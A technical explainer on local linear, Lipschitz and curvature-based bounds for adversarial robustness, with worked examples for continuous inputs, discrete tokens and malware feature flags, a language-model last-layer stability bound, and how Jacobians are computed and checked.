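# Local linear bounds on adversarial robustness, and why they fail for discrete inputs

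## What is being bounded, and for which inputs?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a computer program, to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial robustness is the study of how much someone must alter an input to deliberately change its assigned class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the question to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to find such changes for neural networks by following gradients.

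A local linear bound is one quick way to quantify robustness. To compute it, we replace the network near one input with a linear function that has the same value and slope there, then find where that function crosses into another class.

### Scores, margins and budgets

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class $c$ with the highest score. The margin over a competing class $j$ is $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. If an image gets scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for fox, the prediction is cat, with a margin of 2 over dog and 3 over fox. The prediction changes when one of these margins reaches zero.

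An adversarial example is a changed input $x + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong although the change $\delta$ is small. "Small" needs a number, the perturbation budget, and a way of measuring $\delta$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes both part of the definition, so that an input is never simply "robust" but robust to changes of a given size in a given norm. (Some definitions compare the new prediction with the true label, others with the old prediction. For an input that the classifier gets right to begin with, the two agree.)

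The usual ways of measuring $\delta$ are these, with $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4)$ as the example:

- L0 counts the entries that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length: $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$.
- L-infinity takes the largest single change: 0.4.

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling $\delta$ leaves it unchanged, but it is usually grouped with them. A typical budget for images is an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The limit approximates the requirement that a person would still see the same picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, since a classifier that acquires it may still fail under a rotation or a change of lighting. They add that even this restricted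 problem remains largely unsolved.

### An attack result, a certificate and an estimate

For a given input and norm, the quantity of interest is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. For networks built from ReLUs (units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger), computing this distance exactly is NP-complete, as *CNN-Cert* (2018) notes, so in practice people compute something else. The literature calls several different quantities "bounds" on this distance, which causes much confusion.

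An attack searches for a change to the input that makes the model fail. If it finds one of length 0.5, the nearest failure is at most 0.5 away, so a successful attack gives an upper limit on that distance. A failed attack does not give a lower limit, because a better search might have succeeded.

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size alters the prediction, so that size is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input the model classifies differently. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, gave an early certificate for neural networks with one hidden layer. Their network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. The certificate guaranteed a much higher limit, 35%, on the error under any attack, known or not, that changes each pixel by at most 0.1.

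An estimate is not proven to be either a lower or an upper bound. The standard example is CLEVER, a score introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It samples gradients around an input, extrapolates to the steepest one in the neighbourhood, and uses that to estimate a lower bound. Weng and colleagues were clear that the score is an estimate, but some readers took it for a certificate. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites an analysis by Goodfellow in which CLEVER fails to estimate the bound correctly even in theoretical settings.

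The gap between a certificate and an attack result can be wide. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which used ten MNIST digits, the certified distances for networks with ordinary or adversarial training were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which an attack succeeded. The true distance lay between the two, but neither method could determine it exactly. The 2020 survey mentions another comparison with a gap of five orders of magnitude.

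Some papers bound the worst-case loss (how wrong the classifier can become within a budget) instead of the distance, which reverses the roles of "upper" and "lower". Raghunathan and colleagues therefore call their certificate an upper bound, and an attack gives them a lower bound.

### The case where the linear calculation is exact

The Jacobian of a classifier is the matrix of partial derivatives of its scores with respect to its inputs. It has one row per class and one column per input feature. Row $i$ is the gradient of score $i$, and its entry in column $k$ is the rate at which that score changes as feature $k$ changes. Subtracting row $j$ from row $c$ gives the gradient of the margin between classes $c$ and $j$.

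Suppose the margin changes by $w^\top\delta$ (multiply each entry of $\delta$ by its weight in $w$ and add up). The dual norm of $w$ is the largest change possible when $\delta$ has length at most 1 in a given norm. Under an L-infinity limit, every feature can move by 1, so the largest change is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of $w$. Under an L1 limit, the largest change comes from moving only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which gives the L-infinity norm of $w$. Under an L2 limit, it comes from moving along $w$ itself, which gives the L2 norm of $w$. In general, the dual of the $L_p$ norm is the $L_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. L0 has no useful dual of this kind, because limiting how many features move doesn't limit how far each one moves.

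Now take a linear classifier with two features and two classes, whose margin is

$$m(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5.$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ the margin is 2, and the gradient is $w = (3, 4)$ everywhere. How far is $x$ from the decision boundary?

| Budget measured in | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the boundary | A shortest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, −2/7) |
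| L1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient $w$. Hölder's inequality implies that a change of length $r$ lowers the margin by at most $r$ times the dual norm of $w$, so any change shorter than this distance is certified to leave the margin positive. Each change in the last column of the table has exactly this length and brings the margin to zero, so going slightly further in the same direction alters the prediction and gives an attack. The distance is therefore exact. Zhao gives the general formula, and a lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves it for every $L_p$ norm with $p \geq 1$.

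The margin on its own says nothing about distance. Double every weight and the constant term, and the margin at $(1, 1)$ becomes 4 while the classifier makes the same predictions as before. The dual norm doubles too, and the distances stay put. (The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses "decision margin" for the distance itself, so a reader who moves between sources has to check which quantity is meant.)

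With more than two classes, one divides the margin by the dual norm of its gradient for each competing class and keeps the smallest result. The runner-up class does not always have the nearest boundary. If the runner-up has a margin of 2 and a gradient of dual norm 5, the division puts its boundary 0.4 away, while a third class with a margin of 3 and a gradient of dual norm 10 has its boundary only 0.3 away.

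The choice of norm matters far more when there are many features. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01, and an input has a margin of 2. The L2 norm of the weights is 1, so the L2 distance to the decision boundary is 2. The L1 norm is 100, so the L-infinity distance is only 0.02, which means that changing every feature by 0.02 in the direction that reduces the margin is enough to reach the boundary. Zhao considers this accumulation of small effects the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

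A neural network's Jacobian varies from one input to the next, so the first-order radius, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient, is only an estimate unless we also bound how steep the network gets elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

### Inputs that come in whole steps

The examples so far assume that every feature can vary continuously. This is nearly true for images. A stored pixel takes one of 256 values, but the steps are so fine that researchers ignore them. NIST classifies images as a continuous domain, where gradient methods apply directly, and text as a discrete one. The features of a discrete input take values from a finite set, with no valid values in between.

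A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and each word in "this was a good movie" is one token. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, a list of 10,000 numbers with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the sentence becomes 50,000 numbers, five of which are 1. The model multiplies each one-hot vector by a table of learned numbers, which selects one row of the table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of real numbers. One of the models attacked in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) uses embeddings of 300 numbers. The embedding space is continuous, but only 10,000 points in it correspond to tokens.

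One change to a sentence is a swap, the replacement of one token by another. In one-hot terms, swapping "good" for "bad" subtracts 1 at one place and adds 1 at another. Its L1 length is 2, its L2 length is $\sqrt{2}$, and no swap is any shorter than that. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, a method that attacks text classifiers by ranking such replacements, therefore set the budget as a number of replacements and called it an L0 distance. (They counted positions in the text. Counting entries of the one-hot vectors would give 2 per swap.)

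The number of swaps doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. "This was a bad movie" is one swap away from the original, but a classifier of film reviews *should* change its answer. So Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed word swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they ruled out function words such as "the". Under those rules they could build only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the test sentences the classifier had got right. More generally, Kuleshov and colleagues replace the norm with a distance designed for each domain. In their gene-classification task, two DNA sequences are at distance zero if they encode the same protein and infinitely far apart otherwise.

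The other example is a malware detector for Android apps. DREBIN, a method from 2014, reads an app's files without running them and extracts text strings that describe what the app contains, such as the permissions it requests (to send text messages, for example), the functions it calls, and network addresses. The detector's input is a list of flags, one per known string, each 1 if the string is present and 0 if it is absent. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes the original data as covering 129,013 apps and 545,333 flags, with about 48 flags set to 1 in an average app. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses a benchmark with 1,461,078 flags.

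Each change flips a single flag. If $k$ flags flip, the L0 and L1 lengths are both $k$, the L2 length is $\sqrt{k}$, and the L-infinity length is 1 however large $k$ is. An L-infinity budget below 1 therefore allows no flips, and a budget of 1 allows any app to be turned into any other. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues write their attacker's budget as an L1 limit of $k$, which means at most $k$ flips.

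Flips in the list also don't correspond one-to-one with edits to the app. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues point out that a changed list of flags may not correspond to any working app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) only allows the attacker to add material, since deleting code might break the malware, so flags can change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. This attacker transplants slices of code from harmless apps, and one slice can add several new strings, but a string outside the detector's fixed vocabulary doesn't change any flags.

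Flags are similar to tokens in how a neural network represents them. Herzog and colleagues observe that the first layer of a network over such flags is itself a table of embeddings, in which each flag has one column of weights, and that the layer adds up the columns of the flags that are set. An app's flags are either 0 or 1, so flipping one from 0 to 1 always adds a whole column.

If the two features of the earlier linear classifier are flags, both set to 1, the L2 calculation gives a distance of 0.4 and leads to the input $(0.76,\ 0.68)$, which describes no app. The L1 calculation gives half a flip. The true answer is one flip, since removing either flag lowers the margin from 2 to −1 or −2 and changes the prediction. The error is small here because a linear classifier has the same slope all the way from 1 to 0. A neural network's slope can change over that range, and its derivative at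 1 describes only nearby inputs, such as 0.999. Software can compute this derivative for a token or a flag as readily as for a pixel, because the network's formula accepts any real number. But the first-order radius assumes that arbitrarily small changes are possible, and the smallest possible change to a flag is the full step between 0 and 1.

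## How does a derivative yield a robustness bound, and what must be assumed?

The first-order radius of a neural network is an estimate, and we can't turn it into a guarantee unless we know a limit on how much the gradient can change as the input moves.

### The first-order radius

Let $m(x)$ be the margin over one competing class and $g$ the dual norm of its gradient at $x$. The local linearisation replaces the margin near $x$ with its first-order Taylor expansion:

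$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)^\top \delta.$$

By the definition of the dual norm, a change of length $r$ can lower the right-hand side by at most $rg$, and some change of that length does lower it by that much. So the right-hand side first reaches zero at

$$r_1 = \frac{m(x)}{g},$$

which is the first-order radius. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, state the L2 version and credit it to DeepFool, an attack that steps to the boundary of the linearised network, linearises again there, and repeats until the prediction changes.

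The result depends on which output we differentiate. Classifiers usually pass their scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't move the decision boundary, but it does change the estimated distance to it. The earlier linear classifier, with margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, has a margin of 2 at $(1,1)$, an L2 gradient norm of 5 and a true distance of 0.4. After the softmax, the two classes have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Their difference is 0.76 and its gradient has norm 1.05, so dividing the difference by the norm gives an estimated distance of 0.73. This estimate is too large because the softmax flattens out as the classifier becomes more confident, which makes the slope at a confident prediction much shallower than near the boundary. Jakubovitz and Giryes differentiate the scores before the softmax,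 which avoids this particular error.

### Bounding all the scores at once

Instead of following one margin, we can ask how far the whole list of scores moves. The operator norm of the Jacobian, $\|J(x)\|$, is the largest output change per unit of input change that the linearised network allows. So

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le \|J(x)\|\,\|\delta\| + \text{remainder},$$

where the remainder is the length of the linearisation error. For a differentiable network the remainder becomes negligible compared with $\|\delta\|$ as $\delta$ shrinks. At a fixed budget it can be any size.

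If the scores move by an L2 distance $s$, the margin $m$ falls by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, which happens when the predicted class's score drops by $s/\sqrt{2}$ and a competing score rises by the same amount. If we ignore the remainder, the predicted class therefore cannot change within a radius of $m/(\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|)$. Jakubovitz and Giryes prove a version of this with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is easier to compute than the L2 operator norm and never smaller. They describe the result as a lower bound, but it bounds the first-order radius, not the true distance.

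This form is often much looser than the first-order radius, because the Jacobian includes changes that all the scores share. Suppose the linear classifier above has scores $1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.5$ and its negative. The Jacobian's Frobenius norm is 3.54 and the radius is 0.4, which is correct. If we add $10x_1$ to both scores, every margin and prediction stays the same, but the Frobenius norm rises to 14.6 and the radius falls to 0.1.

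A form of the mean value theorem gives a bound without a remainder: the output change is at most $\|J(x')\|_F\,\|\delta\|$ for some point $x'$ on the line between the old input and the new one. We don't know which point, and the Jacobian's norm may be larger there than at the old input. In a network that Jakubovitz and Giryes trained on MNIST digits, the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm was 0.14 at the original digits and 0.19 at digits that DeepFool had altered. Further training with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian lowered these averages to 0.032 and 0.055, but the relative gap between them widened from about 34% to 75%, perhaps partly because DeepFool had to move the digits further.

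### A certificate from the steepest gradient in a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turn the estimate into a certificate. They write the new margin as the old one plus everything that accumulates along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$:

$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla m(x+t\delta)^\top \delta \, dt.$$

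Let $L(R)$ be the largest dual norm that the margin's gradient has anywhere in the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. This is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. As long as the line stays inside the ball, the integral cannot fall below $-L(R)\,\|\delta\|$, so the margin stays positive for every change shorter than $m/L(R)$. We know nothing about gradients outside the ball, so we also have to cap the radius at $R$:

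$$r = \min\left\{\frac{m(x)}{L(R)},\ R\right\}.$$

With several competing classes, we again take the smallest result. Weng and colleagues picture the bound as a double cone with its tip at the current margin and sides of slope $\pm L$. The margin can lie anywhere inside the cone, so the earliest point where it could reach zero is where the cone's lower side reaches zero.

We can choose $R$. A larger ball raises the cap but can only increase $L(R)$, so the best $R$ usually makes the two terms equal.

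Earlier work had proposed using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The transitions determine the global constant, so it gives a poor bound even for an input in the middle of a flat region. In their experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones, so the radii were up to 8 times larger.

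The hard part is finding $L(R)$. The steepest gradient among a sample of points in the ball isn't enough, since a steeper one may lie between them, so CLEVER's score is an estimate and not a certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko derive an upper limit for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $u$, and its slope rises from 0 to 1 as that sum increases. Inside an L2 ball of radius $R$ the sum can move by at most $R\|u\|_2$, so the unit's slope stays between two numbers that we can compute from $x$ alone. Adding up the worst cases for every pair of units gives an upper limit on the gradient. This limit is valid but too high, because different units reach their worst cases at different points in the ball. With more layers, the method would have to follow almost every path through the network separately,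 and the computation would grow rapidly.

### Using a bound on curvature

Another way to limit the gradient's change is to bound the curvature. Suppose the second derivatives of the margin have norm at most $K$ throughout a ball. Taylor's theorem then gives, for every change of length $r$ inside it,

$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - g\,r - \frac{K}{2}r^2.$$

The prediction cannot change until the right-hand side reaches zero, so we solve $g\,r + \tfrac{K}{2}r^2 = m$ for the positive root:

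$$r_2 = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Km}}{K}.$$

With a margin of 2, a gradient norm of 4 and $K = 8$, the equation is $4r + 4r^2 = 2$, and its positive root is $(-4 + \sqrt{48})/8 \approx 0.37$. The first-order radius is 0.5.

The same curvature bound also gives a local Lipschitz certificate. If the gradient norm starts at 4 and grows by at most 8 per unit of distance, it is at most $4 + 8R$ within distance $R$. Solving $R = 2/(4+8R)$ gives a radius of 0.31. This is smaller than the 0.37 from the second-order formula because the Lipschitz argument uses the bound $4 + 8R$ for the whole distance, whereas the second-order formula lets the gradient norm grow with distance.

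| Calculation | Radius | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by gradient norm at the point | 0.50 | estimate |
| Margin divided by steepest gradient in the ball | 0.31 | certificate |
| Curvature at most 8 in the ball | 0.37 | certificate |

No radius larger than 0.37 can be guaranteed from these numbers, because a margin of $2 - 4t - 4t^2$ at distance $t$ from the input satisfies every condition and reaches zero at $t \approx 0.37$. This margin falls to −1 by $t = 0.5$, so the first-order radius would be too large. The first-order radius would be too small for a margin of $2 - 4t + 4t^2$, which also satisfies the conditions but never falls below 1.

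The relative gap between the two radii depends on the ratio $Km/g^2$. When the ratio is 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 5% smaller than the first-order one. In the worked example the ratio is 1, and the guaranteed radius is 27% smaller. The ratio is largest where the gradient is small, which is also where the first-order radius is largest. If the gradient norm in the example were 0 instead of 4, the first-order radius would be infinite, while the guaranteed radius would only rise to 0.71.

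### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption is differentiability, since without it there may be no gradient to use. If a network rounds its inputs first, its output is constant between rounding thresholds and jumps at each one, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. The first-order radius is then infinite, and so is $m/L$ if we compute $L$ from those gradients. The integral in the proof of the certificate doesn't include the jumps. Kinks, such as the corner in a ReLU, cause less trouble because the output still changes continuously. Weng and colleagues extend the certificate to ReLU networks by replacing the gradient norm with the steepest one-sided slope in any direction. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), describes a more general tool, the Clarke sub-differential. At a kink, it consists of the limits of the gradients at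 nearby smooth points and everything between those limits.

The second-order radius also needs a finite $K$. If the true bound in the worked example were 800 instead of 8, the guaranteed radius would be 0.07, even though the margin and the gradient at the input would be the same. Measurements at $x$ can't rule this out, because even the second derivatives at $x$ don't limit the second derivatives a short distance away. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero everywhere they exist, so a careless calculation gives $K = 0$ and a radius of 0.5. That radius isn't guaranteed, because the gradient jumps at each kink and no finite $K$ bounds its rate of change there.

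Both certificates are local. If we have established $K$ or $L$ only up to a distance of 0.2, we can certify at most 0.2, even if the formula gives 0.37.

The formulas also all treat every point in the ball as a valid input. This is slightly wrong for images, since a black pixel cannot get darker. The certificate still holds, because the attacker has fewer options than the formulas allow for, but it may be smaller than necessary. Hein and Andriushchenko suggest taking the steepest gradient only over the part of the ball where all pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

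The bound holds because the set of allowed images is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Luo and colleagues state the same condition for the general result that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm. Suppose instead that the valid inputs formed two separate regions, with a margin of 2 throughout one and −1 throughout the other. The gradient would be zero at every valid input, but moving from one region to the other would change the prediction. For tokens or flags, each valid value is a region containing a single point. We can still certify a ball by including the invalid points between the regions. But for a list of flags, an L2 certificate of 0.4 is true but useless, since the nearest other valid input is at distance 1.

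### ReLU networks are linear up to an edge

For a ReLU network, we can work out exactly how far the local linearisation holds. The activation pattern is the set of ReLUs that are on, meaning they output their input instead of zero. While the pattern stays the same, every layer multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant and the linearisation error is zero.

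Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, describe the region in which this holds. Within the region, the value $z$ that enters each ReLU is itself a linear function of the network's input. The unit switches where $z = 0$, which is a flat plane in the input space, and the pattern requires the input to stay on one side of it. All of these planes together enclose a convex polyhedron. The L2 distance from $x$ to one plane is $|z|/\|\nabla z\|_2$, which is the division behind the first-order radius, with a hidden unit's value in place of the margin. The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest of these values over all hidden units:

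$$\rho(x) = \min_{\text{units}} \frac{|z|}{\|\nabla z\|_2}.$$

(For other norms, we put the dual norm in the denominator.)

If the first-order radius is no larger than $\rho$, it is the exact distance to the decision boundary. If it is larger, the linear function only certifies the prediction up to $\rho$. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and the margin

$$m(x) = 6 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2).$$

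At $x = 0$ the first unit is on and the second is off. The margin is 2, the gradient norm is 4, and the first-order radius is 0.5. The first unit switches at a distance of 1 and the second at 0.2, so $\rho = 0.2$. Beyond $x = 0.2$ the second unit makes the slope three times as steep, and the prediction changes at $x = 0.3$. The gradient at 0 does not depend on the second unit's weight, because that unit is off. If the weight were +8 instead of −8, the margin would start to rise at 0.2 and the prediction would never change.

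The price of $\rho$ is that we need the gradient of every hidden unit and not just the gradient of the output. Lee and colleagues compute all of them by running the network on about as many altered copies of the input as it has features. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 features, and for training at that size they use a random subset. The edge is also only as far away as the closest unit is to switching, so adding units to a network can bring the edge nearer but never push it further out. Their remedy is to train the network so that the planes move away from the data. (The formula can be pessimistic, since two neighbouring regions sometimes have the same slope.)

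A prediction can lie in a wide linear region and still not be robust. Lee and colleagues stress that a stable gradient may be large or small. A linear classifier has one region that covers the entire input space, but with 10,000 small weights it can still be very easy to attack. The region's width determines how far we can trust the linear estimate, but that estimate may be tiny.

### A Jacobian bound at a language model's last layer

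The output-change form is still in use. In February 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, proposed the Token Constraint Bound, a measure of how stable a language model's next-token prediction is. Before it predicts a token, the model has condensed the text so far into a hidden state $h$, a list of real numbers. Its last layer computes a score for each token by multiplying the token's output embedding $w_i$ with $h$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $o_i$. Liu and colleagues choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ for the L2 change in the list of probabilities and divide it by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $h$:

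$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F}, \qquad \|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of the output embeddings. A token adds to the norm if it is likely and its embedding lies far from the average. The formula for the norm is exact, but the bound is approximate because it ignores the remainder. Liu and colleagues say that the bound holds to a first-order approximation.

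For this layer we can check the approximation by hand. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings at a distance of 1 from each other. The scores are linear in $h$, so the distance to a tie is simply the difference between the two scores. With a tolerance of 0.01, the numbers are:

| Score difference | Token Constraint Bound | Change in $h$ that really moves the probabilities by 0.01 | Change in $h$ that ties the tokens |
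|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 5 |
| 11.29 | 566 | 6.3 | 11.29 |

The bound is accurate at a tie and about 90 times too large for the most confident prediction. At a score difference of 11.29, the softmax is so flat that the probabilities barely respond to small changes, and the linear estimate extrapolates that flatness far past the point where the other token becomes more probable.

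A Lipschitz constant gives a real certificate here as well. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has an L2 Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, where some earlier papers had used 1. The probabilities therefore change by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|\,\|\Delta h\|$ for a change $\Delta h$ of any size, where $\|W\|$ is the L2 operator norm of the matrix of output embeddings. If the two embeddings lie on opposite sides of zero, this bound certifies a radius of 0.028 for every $h$. That radius is as good as possible at a tie, but more than 200 times too small in the last row.

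Liu and colleagues set the tolerance to 1.0 in all of their experiments, although an appendix suggests a small value such as 0.01. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so a tolerance of 1.0 leaves room for the top token to change. They reply in advance that they only compare values with one another, so the scale doesn't matter. That is fair for rankings, but it means that a reader shouldn't take the reported numbers as distances. One of them is 49,450, for an answer with a score difference of 11.29. (The two-token model with a tolerance of 1.0 gives about 57,000 for the same difference, and a change of 11.29 is enough to tie its tokens.)

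The experiments use the exact norm. To explain how the bound behaves, Liu and colleagues also derive a statistical shortcut, $\epsilon\sqrt{V_{\text{eff}}/(d\sigma^2)}$, where $d$ is the length of $h$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the embedding entries, and $V_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective vocabulary size (1 for a certain prediction, 50 for fifty equally likely tokens). The shortcut makes these approximations:

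- It treats the entries of the embeddings as independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. Trained embeddings have a lot of structure, such as clusters of related tokens.
- It treats the probabilities as uncorrelated with the embeddings, although the model computes the former from the latter. The paper warns that this may introduce a bias when one token dominates.
- It replaces the norm for the actual embeddings with the root mean square over random ones.
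- It assumes a diffuse prediction, in which no token has a large probability.

According to the shortcut, less certain predictions should get larger bounds. In 309 varied prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size. It correlated at −0.40 with the score difference between the top two tokens, so larger bounds tended to go with smaller differences. In 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, the correlation with the score difference was +0.62. The score difference divided by the distance between the two embeddings is therefore a better measure of when the top token will change, and it is exact for this layer.

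Some evidence suggests that the bound is useful for comparing prompts. Liu and colleagues tuned some prompts for both accuracy and a high bound, and chose others for low perplexity, meaning that the model gave the correct answer a high probability. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.72 for the tuned prompts and 0.70 for the others, but under small alterations to the prompts, worst-case accuracy was 0.65 for the tuned prompts and 0.40 for the others. However, a high bound doesn't indicate a correct answer. When they added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week to a school maths problem, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while the bound rose from 8.2 to 47.

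The bound also starts from a change in $h$, which can be arbitrarily small. A user, however, changes the prompt one token at a time, and the earlier layers determine how far each change moves $h$. The last layer's Jacobian contains no information about that distance.

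## How are the derivatives computed and checked with finite differences?

The radii in the previous section are all computed from the gradient of a margin or the norm of a Jacobian. Software computes both by automatic differentiation, which is exact apart from rounding. A finite difference approximates a derivative by dividing the change in output over a chosen step by the step's length. It needs only the network's outputs, so it makes a good independent check.

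### Products with the Jacobian

A network is a long program made of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. Automatic differentiation takes the derivative of each operation and combines them with the chain rule. As a small example, take the function with outputs $y_1 = x_1^3$ and $y_2 = 4x_1x_2 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Its Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

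For a large network we rarely want the whole matrix, and software computes products with it instead.

The Jacobian-vector product $Jv$ is the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves in direction $v$. Forward mode computes it by tracking the value and rate of change of every intermediate result as the program runs. For $v = (1, 0)$, $x_1$ has rate 1 and $x_2$ has rate 0. By the product rule, $x_1x_2$ has rate 1, so $y_2$ has rate 4. The cube $x_1^3$ has rate 3, which gives $Jv = (3, 4)$.

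The vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$ is the gradient of the weighted sum $u_1y_1 + u_2y_2$ with respect to the inputs. Reverse mode computes it by working backwards from the outputs. For $u = (3, 4)$, the output $y_2$ contributes 16 to each input through the product $x_1x_2$ and another 4 directly to $x_2$. The output $y_1$ adds $3 \times 3 = 9$ to $x_1$, so $J^\top u = (16 + 9, 16 + 4) = (25, 20)$.

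Each product takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Forward mode needs one run per input feature to build a full gradient, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as computationally expensive when there are many features. Reverse mode needs one run per output. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes, that means 3,072 runs in forward mode and ten in reverse mode. A margin is a single output, so one backward run gives its whole gradient, which is the only derivative the first-order radius needs. Reverse mode uses more memory because it has to keep the intermediate results for the backward run, while forward mode can discard them as it goes.

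Automatic differentiation uses no step size, and the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) rates it as accurate as symbolic differentiation. It can still return a wrong answer at the kink of a ReLU, where the software must assign a slope. Luo and colleagues warn that this choice can make Lipschitz estimates inaccurate. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is 1. At $x = 0$, however, the software returns 0 if it assigns the kink a slope of 0, and 2 if it assigns a slope of 1.

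A more common mistake is to differentiate the sum of a batch's outputs when each output depends on more than its own input. Programmers often use this sum to get the gradients for many inputs in one backward run, and it works if each output depends only on its own input. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, a study of networks trained to satisfy physics equations, show that it gives wrong gradients without raising an error when the network uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each value using the average and spread of the batch. For example, suppose a layer subtracts the batch average from each of two inputs. Raising the first input by 1 raises its output by 1/2, so the correct slope is 1/2. But the two outputs always sum to zero, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the first-order radius is computed as infinite. Running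 the network in evaluation mode, which uses fixed statistics instead of the batch's own, avoids the problem.

### Power iteration

To bound all the scores at once, we need the operator norm of the Jacobian. For L2 this is the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, the most by which $J$ can stretch a vector of length 1. Power iteration finds it using only the two products:

1. Choose a random vector $v$ of length 1.
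2. Compute $u = Jv$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$.
3. Compute $J^\top u$.
4. Divide the result by its own length, use it as the new $v$, and return to step 2.

In the example above, if we start from $v = (1, 0)$, the first estimate is the length of $(3, 4)$, which is 5. The next $v$ is $(25, 20)$ scaled to length 1, which raises the estimate to 6.672. The estimate is 6.7077 after another iteration, and the true value is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7082$.

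The method works because each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the most-stretched direction by $\sigma_1^2$, and the parts along other directions by the squares of smaller singular values. Here the squares are 45 and 5, so each round makes the other part nine times smaller relative to the part along the most-stretched direction. Convergence is slow if the second-largest singular value is close to the largest.

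Each estimate is the amount by which the matrix stretches some unit vector, so it cannot exceed $\sigma_1$. If we stop too early, the norm is too small and the radius is too large, which is dangerous because it overstates robustness. Stopping at 5 in the example would make the radius 34% too large.

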